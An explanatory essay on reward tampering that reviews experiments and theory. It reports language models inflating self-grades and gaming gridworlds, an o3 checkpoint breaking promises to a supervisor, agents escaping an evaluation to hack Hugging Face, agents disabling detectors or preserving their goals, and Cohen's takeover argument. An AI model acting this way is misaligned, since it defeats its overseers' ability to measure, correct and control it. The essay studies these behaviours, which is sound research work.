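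When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, they rose to about 0.95, while the external score was about 0.05. In the control condition, where the grades did not determine the reward, the external score was about 0.20. The grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 in the first condition and about 0.55 in the control, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret because the external score was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can have low overlap. Inflation on film reviews was much smaller, about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

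The selfgrade reward did not depend on the summary, so training did not select for good summaries. The low score therefore does not show that Llama weighed good summaries against easy reward and chose the reward. The experiment shows how easily REINFORCE finds the shortcut of writing a higher number, but it does not test whether the models would look for a different route to reward if their grades stopped counting.

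Metoyer's door-and-key experiment is more puzzling, because the agents did badly even by the standard of their own reward. Each agent had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Every need started at 0.5, and the agent's total drive $D$ was the sum of their squares, or 0.75. Needs grew over time, and each step paid the agent for any reduction in drive, in addition to a task reward for reaching the goal. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the payments for relief add up to

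$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

because the intermediate terms cancel and drive can't be negative. The same cap holds when the agent discounts later rewards. An action that resets all the needs to zero can therefore never earn more than 0.75 in total, however often the agent uses it. Finishing the task in 17 of the 640 available steps pays about 0.98 on its own. In the layouts and settings that Metoyer checked, the best course was to solve the task and press reset once or twice on the way.

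The agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without a working reset action, and in 2 of 80 with one. On a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it. The agents that could reset their needs kept acting close to randomly rather than pressing reset constantly. They pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14% for a uniformly random agent with seven actions. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. They earned about 0.7 in discounted reward, less than half of what the best solutions would have earned on the same layouts.

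So a maximiser of this reward would have solved the task, and PPO did not produce one. That fits Turner's claim that training need not instil the pursuit of reward, but designers still don't get the task done. In one setting, 11 of 20 agents solved the door task without a satisfaction signal, compared with 1 of 20 when the agent could reset the signal. Metoyer tested one algorithm on two small tasks, and reports that 9 of his 23 preregistered hypotheses failed, including one that agents would first learn the task and then unlearn it.

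*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017, into text for language models. In several of these environments, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden score for what the designers intended. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. GPT-4.1-mini had a similar gap, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

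The prompts gave the models the grid, their identity and the available actions, but not the objective or the reward. A model that wandered to the bucket without understanding it would produce the same gap. In another environment, a shortcut carries a penalty that the observed reward includes only when the supervisor is present. The untrained models took the shortcut with or without the supervisor. A competent reward-seeker would have avoided it under supervision, so their behaviour looks more like ignorance of the penalty.

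Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the environments, excluding the tomato one. In the supervisor environment, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on observed reward and 10 on the hidden score. The largest model reached about 40 on observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao describe it as locked into the exploit like the smaller ones. But 40 is close to the maximum observed reward, which leaves little room for penalties the model could see. So it may have learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was away, which would be closer to reward-seeking.

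In a boat race, the larger models learned to step back and forth over one rewarded tile, which earned them about 22 in observed reward, although completing laps could have earned about 50. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones, so it can't reinforce a full lap unless at least one attempt includes one. Finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves did not help where Çağatan and Zhao tried them. A small bonus for randomness did not change the exploits, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

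### Language models that reason about their graders

Researchers have tested whether learning one exploit leads larger language models to others. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that could be gamed. Some models went on to tamper with their own reward, which they had not been trained to do, though in well under 1% of trials. According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, showed that rewarding a model for unintended exploits can lead to misaligned behaviour well outside the tasks on which it learned them. A narrow habit of gaming tests would not by itself predict that. A new interest in reward could explain it, but a general change in the model's character could explain it equally well.

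Højmark and colleagues tried to isolate models' interest in reward by training them on thousands of synthetic memos, articles and papers that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents did not show AI systems acting on those preferences, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt does not work well, because models may recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

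Each comparison uses two copies of a model. One copy learns that the grader prefers some feature of code, say list comprehensions, while users prefer loops. The other learns the reverse. If the first copy writes many more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The method was tested on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified whom each was trained to please. It had trouble with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader's preferences on three of four evaluations.

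The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

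A further experiment tested whether models had learned a goal or only a habit. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the files that tested their work. Documents about the grader's preference on list comprehensions affected these models more than the original versions. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 86 in the trained version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a model that had learned only that trick should have responded to them no more than the original did, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader.

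This is the best evidence here that training can instil a concern with the grader, and it counts against the view that tampering is always a narrow habit. It doesn't settle the dispute with Turner, who allowed that agents might acquire weaker, secondary values about reward. A model can defer to its grader on quotation marks without preferring reward to everything else. Højmark and colleagues also studied only one production training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Their method needed a lot of tuning, and they acknowledge that if it found nothing in a new model, it would be hard to know whether the model wasn't reward-seeking or the set of documents was poor.

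*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines, for the evaluator METR, an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents did this to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

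### Training an agent not to tamper

Training might also teach an agent not to tamper. In the toy problem, the designers could subtract 1 from the reward whenever the signal $Q$ detects a fake way of obtaining it. If $Q$ detects the sticker with probability $q$, the sticker is worth $1 - q$. The apricot is still worth 0.81, so a reward maximiser prefers it as long as $Q$ detects more than 19% of stickers.

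In Metoyer's experiment, a penalty of 0.1 for pressing reset restored performance on the task, which suggests that such a penalty can work on a simple learner. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small, and 7 of the 20 agents still pressed reset at least once per episode. At a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 solved the task. However, the environment applied the penalty to every press, and the agents had no way to interfere with it.

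But $Q$ must eventually come within the agent's reach too, as Arbital requires. Suppose the agent can then disable $Q$ in one step and apply the sticker in the next. The reward arrives a step late, so it is worth 0.9, still more than the apricot's 0.81. An agent that learned to maximise reward minus penalties now has a reason to tamper with two devices instead of one. A second detector watching the first would delay the sticker by another step and lower its value to 0.81, equal to the apricot's, until the agent found a way to disable both detectors at once.

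Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt the hope that the agent will have learned something more general before then. Training may change what a model believes about rewards in particular settings without changing its underlying preferences. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts which tricks $Q$ will flag avoids them all, so it scores as well as an agent that cares about apricots, and further training has nothing to correct. As what they call preliminary support, they cite Schoen and colleagues, whose training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Designers can also use *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt asks for the exploit so that using it no longer goes against instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly reduces the harmful generalisation, but undesirable effects can remain.

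Good behaviour after the designers switch $Q$ off would be encouraging, but it can have uninteresting causes. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, a safe agent does not avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the maximum hidden score there because it misidentified the tile as something to collect and moved straight onto it.

Yudkowsky's question about a stranger who interferes with the button distinguishes agents that would get the same result on every test of their own tampering. In the sticker version, the stranger covers the lens with a picture of an apricot, and the reward stays at 1 even though the plate is empty.

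| What the agent has learned | The judge moves to a second camera | A stranger puts a sticker on the lens |
|---|---|---|
| To pursue reward by any means | Puts a sticker on the second camera | Leaves the sticker there and stops fetching apricots |
| To apply stickers, as a habit | Keeps covering the first camera | Probably adds another sticker |
| To pursue reward without tampering | Fetches apricots | Stops fetching apricots |
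| To put apricots on the plate | Fetches apricots | Keeps fetching apricots |

A test in which someone else corrupts the signal distinguishes the last two agents, while moving the camera does not. None of the experiments above includes such a test, but it would be easy to add one to a gridworld.

Yudkowsky allows for an optimistic outcome, in which an agent trained to avoid tampering learns to identify the apricot as its way of solving the problem. This seems more likely if the designers use many unrelated fakes. With only stickers to avoid, "don't touch the lens" is an easier rule to learn than "check whether there is really an apricot". With hundreds of different fakes, checking for the apricot might become the easier rule. But "avoid whatever $Q$ flags" would also fit all of those cases, and an agent that learned this rule would not avoid a fake that $Q$ misses.

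## Defining the goal on the agent's model of the world

When designers train an agent not to tamper, its goal depends on what the training happens to reinforce. Designers who can write the agent's utility function directly can instead define it on the agent's world model. A plan then scores well if the model predicts an apricot on the plate, and a convincing picture of an apricot adds nothing to the score. Hibbard proposed these *model-based utility functions* to keep agents from using the delusion box, a device that lets Ring and Orseau's agents write their own observations.

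### Learning a model and then scoring it

The agent first looks for the program that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Each candidate $q$ is a program, usually with some randomness, that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce the observations in the history $h$, given the agent's actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior probability $\rho(q)$ halves with each extra bit of program length, so the agent favours shorter programs. No known algorithm always finds the best program, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one.

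In the second step, the agent computes utility from the internal states of the program it has chosen:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of the program's internal states, such as "the apricot went onto the plate at step 5 and stayed there". $P(z \mid h, q)$ is the probability of that history given everything the agent has done and seen, and $u_q(h, z)$ is the utility if that history occurred. If utility is 1 when an apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise, and the histories with an apricot on the plate have a combined probability of 0.7, then $u(h)$ is 0.7. Observations affect $u(h)$ only as evidence about $z$.

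Because the agent starts without a model, Hibbard gives it a temporary utility function that makes it learn about its environment, and later replaces it with the real one. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between the history from which the agent learns its model and the longer, imagined histories it evaluates when planning. The agent judges every imagined future with its current model. If it refitted the model to each imagined future, a plan could score well just by producing observations that lead to a mistaken model.

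### Taping a picture to the lens

Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that an apricot is on the plate. Its camera is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is an apricot. If the camera shows an apricot, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.095}{0.14} \approx 0.68$$

If the agent has taped a picture of an apricot to the lens, the same image appears with probability 1 whatever is on the plate, so the probability is

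$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.1$$

The agent's history includes taping up the picture, and its model attributes the camera image to the picture, so the agent gets a utility of 0.1, the same as if it had done nothing. An agent whose goal was "the camera shows an apricot" would get a utility of 1 from the tape.

Taping over the lens also deprives the agent of information it could use. Suppose a trip to the shop always puts an apricot on the plate but lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. With the lens covered, the agent's best option is to go to the shop, which gives a utility of 0.5. If the lens is clear, it can look first. It sees an apricot 14% of the time, and then it stays at home, with an expected utility of 0.68. Otherwise it goes to the shop. The average is 0.525, so covering the lens would reduce the agent's expected utility by 0.025.

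The same reasoning applies when Yudkowsky's stranger interferes with the signal without the agent's help. If the agent watches the stranger tape up the picture, the probability of an apricot stays at 0.1 and the agent keeps fetching apricots. If it only suspects, with 20% probability, that someone has covered the lens, the image raises the probability of an apricot to about 0.31, and the agent may have reason to check the lens.

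Everitt and Hutter give a short general version of this argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state $\check{s}$, which includes the plate, and the condition $d_s$ of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s})$$

where $B$ again stands for the agent's own probabilities. The condition of the sensors has dropped out, so an action that changes only the sensors adds nothing. If utility depends slightly on the sensors, by at most $\epsilon$, the value differs from this sum by at most $\epsilon$.

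They also show that defining a utility function on states of the world is not enough. A designer could define utility as the reward that the sensors report, which is also a function of the world's state because the sensors are part of the world. An agent with this goal would maximize its utility by making the sensors always report 1. The apricot agent's world model may contain one variable for the fruit and another for the reward input. Only a goal defined on the fruit variable gives the protection in the camera example. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

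### Hibbard's two environments

Hibbard supports his proposal with two small examples and does not claim a proof for agents in general. The first environment has three on/off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. $s$ is on if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was on at the previous step, and off otherwise, but with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It can also switch on a simple delusion box, which replaces both observations with values it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 when its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

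The agent has to discover that this third variable exists. The two observations usually repeat a cycle of seven steps, but two on/off variables have only four combined settings, too few to distinguish seven steps. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if nothing had interrupted it, so some part of the environment must have continued the cycle while the agent was observing its own output. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of short rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that the agent is very likely to learn them after enough training.

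With the box off, the agent can work out $r$ from what it has seen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives its success rate as 99%, but by the book's equations $r$ repeats the value of $s$ that the agent saw one step earlier, so the agent should be right every time. If the agent leaves the box on, it has to guess and is right 50% of the time. Even a single step with the box on lowers the accuracy of the next guess by about one percentage point, because $s$ might have flipped unseen. The box adds no utility, so this small loss is enough to keep the agent from using it.

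In the second environment, the agent's goal is to predict a single observed variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it averages 0.5. The agent can see this variable, which shows that an environmental goal need not concern something hidden. The agent learns to distinguish the variable from its own view of it because the earlier value returns after the agent fakes the view for a step or two.

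These examples favour the proposal in two ways. First, the agent's actions don't affect the variables it cares about, so its utility depends entirely on knowing them. An agent that fetches apricots has less need to know what is happening once the apricot is on the plate. Second, the environments are not fully predictable. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable one, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continued observation, so it would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it. He answers that our universe is not fully predictable either.

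The agents also learn what the box does by using it during training. In Arbital's toy problem, the designers prevent the agent from reaching the lens during training, so it would have to learn in some other way that covering the lens changes the image but not what is on the plate. It might infer this from seeing a napkin cover an apricot. Otherwise, it might treat the first picture it tapes over the lens as evidence of fruit.

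### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into *belief-based rewards*. Many agents plan with a predictive model, which estimates what they will observe if they follow a given policy. The model usually compresses the agent's history into a *belief state*, which could be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal activity of a neural network. A belief-based reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the latest observation.

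In the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds that change what it sees without adding real diamonds. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view includes the fakes, but one computed from the agent's beliefs can exclude them, because the agent saw the real diamond before adding any fakes and can keep track of its location.

In this gridworld, tracking the diamond helps a model trained only to predict observations, because the agent can clear its view. Adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes, and what the agent sees next depends on where the real diamond is. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the diamond would not affect any later observation, and the model could stop tracking it without predicting any worse.

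Everitt and colleagues add that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward function that takes the whole history as input could capture any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of using the belief state is practical, since the agent has already inferred what is happening in the world.

### Reading the beliefs correctly

Belief-based rewards prevent tampering with inputs only if the reward function can determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, as Everitt and colleagues point out, an agent might earn reward without doing the task, by getting itself into a belief state that the function misinterprets. Suppose designers train a reward function on the belief states of an agent that has only seen real apricots. The reward function might learn to respond to "something orange and round on the plate".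 The agent could then put a wax apricot there, knowing that it is wax, and collect the reward because the function misinterprets this accurate belief.

Better training data would help, but designers can only label what they can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables that are latent for the developers. A variable can be latent for some observers and not for others. Neptune was latent for most astronomers when Johann Galle could see it through his telescope. If the agent can tell wax from fruit but the people who label its belief states can't, a reward function trained on their labels will accept wax.

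The model might also not represent the difference between wax and real apricots. If nobody ever touches, cuts or eats the fruit, both lead to the same camera images, so training for prediction does not push the model to distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. The agent would then have a reason to produce the evidence, for example by cutting the apricot open in front of the camera. This works only for tasks where such evidence is possible, and the reward function still has to detect it.

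Two models can also make the same predictions with different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that learn models of the same observable data but may explain it with completely different latent variables. For example, one model might have a variable for the apricot, while another has a variable for "whatever makes the camera show an apricot". Both predict the same images as long as nobody touches the lens. If the second model is three bits shorter, Hibbard's prior makes it eight times as probable. His agent keeps only the most probable program, so it discards the first model.

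An agent could keep both models in mind and plan cautiously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similar ambiguity for an agent that maximises reward. The reward might be whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard or, in a more benign model, depend on satisfying the agent's operators. Both models may remain plausible given the agent's experience. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to test which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result among its plausible models, so it would expect little from the takeover and leave the keyboard alone. This works only if the benign model is still among those it considers.

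Ordinary mistakes in an agent's world model can matter as much as ambiguity. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone whose world model represents a pistol as a hair dryer, and who may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. Hibbard considers such failures much simpler than wireheading, but they show that how well a model-based goal works depends on how accurate the model is.

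### Rewriting the model

An agent that can alter its own world model has another possible shortcut. Suppose it can either rewrite the model to always assign a probability of 0.99 to an apricot being on the plate, or go to the shop, which would put a real apricot there with probability 0.9. If the agent scores plans by what it will believe afterwards, it prefers the rewrite, by 0.99 to 0.9. If it scores them by its present model, it goes to the shop, because it expects the rewrite to leave the probability of an apricot being on the plate at 0.1.

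Everitt and colleagues have the agent evaluate the future with its current predictive model, which removes this direct reason for self-deception. But the model can still change, through tampering or further training, and the reward function may not fit the new version. In their example, two models both assign 90% probability to the world being in state 1 rather than state 2, but one represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second, even though the world had not changed.

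The agent's response to this depends on how it plans. If it recognises that its later choices will follow from its later model, it may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, so that it keeps working towards the same end. It could also let the model change and adjust the reward function to match. If it plans as though its present model will guide all its later choices, and does not expect to learn anything from changes to the model, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed, and that the agent's model and beliefs affect the world only through its actions.

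An agent that preserves its model may also preserve the model's mistakes. Suppose its current model doesn't distinguish apricots from peaches, so its goal is in effect to have either on the plate. It can get one or the other with probability 0.95. If it learned the difference, it would insist on apricots, which it can get with probability only 0.6. Learning would therefore lower its chance of success by its current standard, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid learning.

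*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recognises this conflict. Hibbard wants the agent to update its utility function as its model improves, but notes that the agent might calculate that it should remove those updates. He proposes starting with a separate agent that only observes and learns a model, while many simpler agents act, each in contact with one person. A second agent then acts on the finished model. This lets designers decide how much learning comes before the first utility function, but the second agent is also supposed to keep learning, so the conflict can return.

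An agent whose goal rules out self-deception could still escape by replacing the goal. Hibbard argues that it wouldn't choose to. In his formal version, a policy $\pi$ chooses two things after each history: an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use next. Its value is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\,v(\pi', ha')$$

where $\gamma$ discounts each later step. The agent uses its current utility function $u$ throughout, even for what a modified successor would do. Suppose that switching to another policy would be strictly better than keeping the present one. Then there must be some next observation after which the other policy does strictly better. But the present policy already chooses the best available combination of action and successor after every history, so no other policy can beat it, and the agent has no reason to switch.

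The proof assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment can't read or change the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. A physical agent doesn't clearly meet the second assumption, since its program runs on hardware that other people and machines can reach. Under the third, the agent stays the same whenever modifying itself would be equally good. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that Hibbard therefore shows only that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They define agents for which essentially all optimal policies do. Such an agent has to anticipate the effects of modifying itself and judge them by its current utility function. An agent that ignores later changes to its model has no reason to rewrite the model, but also no reason to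 avoid an action that happens to damage it.

Hibbard notes that his proof isn't specific to model-based utility functions. The proof also doesn't depend on the content of the utility function, so an agent that preserves its goal will preserve a badly chosen one just as carefully.

### A goal for a model that does not exist yet

The designers have to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model themselves and define the goal on it. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based goal, though Hibbard thinks choosing a sensible function of observations would be just as hard. The physical world falls between the two, because designers know a lot about what it contains but can't write out a full model.

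For this middle case, Hibbard admits that the goal must start as a specification to be matched to structures in the learned model. The specification could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health among the variables it has learned. Hibbard assumes the utility function includes algorithms for this matching, but does not discuss how they would work.

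In his first environment, the specification "the environment variable that is not observed" works because the learned model contains exactly one such variable. If the model contained none, the agent would fail or keep exploring to find one, and if it contained two, the specification would be ambiguous. The variable that matches the specification can also change as the agent learns more. For the apricot agent, designers might supply a written description and a hundred photographs of apricots on plates. The learned model could contain variables for the fruit, the camera image and the observer's belief that there is fruit on the plate, and all three may fit the photographs equally well during training.

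## Deciding which cause of a label is the goal

An agent can have a goal about the causes of its sense data and still pursue the wrong cause. Yudkowsky says a toy solution to the problem of causal goals would need an algorithm that has a causal model of its environment, can learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data, and can fool its own senses or make fake objects. The algorithm succeeds if it pursues only the causal version of its goal even when it could fool itself. But the belief of a person watching the scene is also a cause of the agent's sense data, so an agent that fooled that person instead of its camera might pass the test.

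Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* deals with this problem. Designers want an agent to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, User1 places various objects in front of the webcam, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees something that looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press labels the scene as a positive example, at the end of a long chain:

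strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it over → strawberry on pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it a strawberry → button press

The designers mean the strawberry on the pedestal, but the agent learns about it only through the button press, which is the "finger" of the title. Several other concepts separate the positive cases from the negative ones about as well as the intended one. "An object from a strawberry farm" would also cover a strawberry leaf. "An object that makes User2 think it is a strawberry" would cover a good plastic fake. "Any chain of events that ends with the button going down" would cover the fake and a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

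### Why mistakes favour the button

If User2 never makes a mistake, these concepts fit the training data equally well unless the scenes happen to include something like a leaf. Her mistakes do distinguish them. In Arbital's example, she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Nothing about strawberries, farms or her beliefs explains that label. To predict the labels as accurately as possible, an agent has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. Similarly, if the training set includes some convincing fakes, the most accurate concept has to include what makes a person believe that something is a strawberry.

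A strawberry affects the label only by causing a button press, so a concept defined near the button reflects everything earlier in the chain, while one defined near the strawberry misses what happens later. Arbital concludes that for an agent that understands the whole chain, the concept that best fits the labels will always be "whatever makes the button go down".

An agent that understands fruit but not people may therefore learn "strawberry" as its goal at first, then switch to a different goal once it understands User2. Arbital warns that this problem might first appear when the agent is already very capable.

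To see how large the effect can be, suppose that of 1,000 labels, 15 are positive labels for fakes that fooled User2 and 5 are slips of her hand. The agent compares concepts by the number of bits needed to state each one and list the labels it gets wrong. Each label is either yes or no, so the list needs only the positions of the errors. There are $\binom{1000}{20}$ ways to choose 20 positions out of 1,000, so specifying one choice takes $\log_2 \binom{1000}{20} \approx 138$ bits.

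| Concept | Labels it gets wrong | Bits to list them |
|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 20 | 138 |
| User2 believes there is a strawberry on the pedestal | 5 | 43 |
| The button is pressed | 0 | 0 |

An agent would choose "strawberry" over "User2 believes it is a strawberry" only if the second concept takes over 95 bits more to state, and over "the button is pressed" only if that concept takes over 138 bits more. 95 bits is about twelve characters of plain text. A description of how a person recognises fruit is surely longer than that, so an agent that knows no psychology would prefer "strawberry" to a concept about User2's beliefs.

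That advantage shrinks as data accumulate. With 10,000 labels and the same error rates, listing the exceptions takes about 1,409 bits for "strawberry" and 450 for User2's belief, so modelling her is worthwhile if it adds fewer than about 959 bits. The agent may also learn psychology for other reasons, such as talking to people. It can then refer to a variable already in its world model instead of describing User2's judgement from scratch. In a model with a million variables, picking out any one of them takes about 20 bits. With the original 1,000 labels, the totals would then be 158 bits for the strawberry, 63 for User2's belief and 20 for the button.

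Allowing for noise doesn't solve this. An agent could adopt the concept "strawberry, with 2% of labels wrong at random", but encoding the labels under that concept takes about 141 bits, slightly more than listing the exceptions. The button takes zero bits only if the agent sees the press. If the agent must predict each label from the scene alone and can't foresee User2's slips, the button has no advantage over her belief. Both still fit the labels better than "strawberry".

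Designers could try to remove the mistakes from the training set. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen considers the same step for a chatbot that may say only what it judges to be true. The chatbot learns from statements that people have labelled, and three concepts could explain the labels: that the statement is true, that a person would judge it true, and that someone presses the right keys to mark it as true. Any labelling mistake rules out the first concept, or counts against it if the learner allows for noise. To avoid mistakes, people would have to label only statements they understand well, but then the labels would also fit the concept "obvious and familiar". Similarly, if User2 labels only fruit that she has cut open and tasted, the agent might learn "a strawberry that User2 has tasted".

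### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Even perfect labels don't determine which cause of the label is the goal if the agent can create new cases for itself. Cohen and colleagues argue this with an example in which the designers have an unrealistically good source of feedback, a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

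The agent has to work out what determines its reward. Cohen writes $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ for the *distal* hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box, and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ for the *proximal* hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera records. There are other hypotheses, such as that the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the program. Because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, all these hypotheses fit the agent's history equally well.

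The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by writing a different number on paper and holding it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that the agent will then remember a reward that didn't match the box, so it can no longer believe that past rewards always have. From then on, it tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.

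The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose that honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera's view would bring 1, and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the test has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each later step. The total expected benefit exceeds the 0.6 given up if the agent has more than 150 steps left.

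A long-term planner would not stop at one piece of paper. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says the agent could always use more resources to make it slightly more certain that the camera will keep recording a 1, since people might interfere or a comet might hit the camera. He and his co-authors therefore expect such an agent to outcompete humanity for energy.

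### What the argument assumes

The argument has six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and plans rationally under uncertainty.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
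6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the agent controlling its own reward. The last two are needed only for the conclusion that it would take over the world to do so.

The assumption about bias matters most for choosing between causes, and whether it holds depends on the agent's situation. Cohen accepts that it probably fails for an agent that has only played chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a much shorter hypothesis than "I am on Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and reward comes from a memory cell in that computer". A chess program would also have difficulty running the test, since it can only move pieces. An agent that works in the physical world already has to model computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to its model. Cohen also expects designers to give advanced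 agents ready-made world models, which would have a similar effect to the million-variable model in the strawberry calculation.

He adds that an agent that rejected the proximal hypothesis without evidence would probably also reject many other reasonable hypotheses, which would make it less capable. This is plausible for a bias that affects everything the agent believes, but less so for one that concerns only its goal. He deliberately made his estimates optimistic, giving a 25% chance that a strong bias would protect at least 35% of very advanced agents whose designers weren't trying to avoid the problem, and a 3% chance that it would protect at least 90%.

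Designers have more control over how much an agent gives up by testing. If it cares only about its next few rewards, an experiment takes up too much of that time. With the numbers above, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead would not bother with the paper. Cohen warns that an agent with a one-hour limit might still plan to break the clock that ends the hour. Designers could also hide the reward from the agent and have it maximise the reward it would have received. The agent could then never find out which hypothesis is right, so it would act on a weighted average of them. According to Cohen, a capable enough agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, but would also devote vast resources to raising the number on the box.

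### Does the agent have to care about reward?

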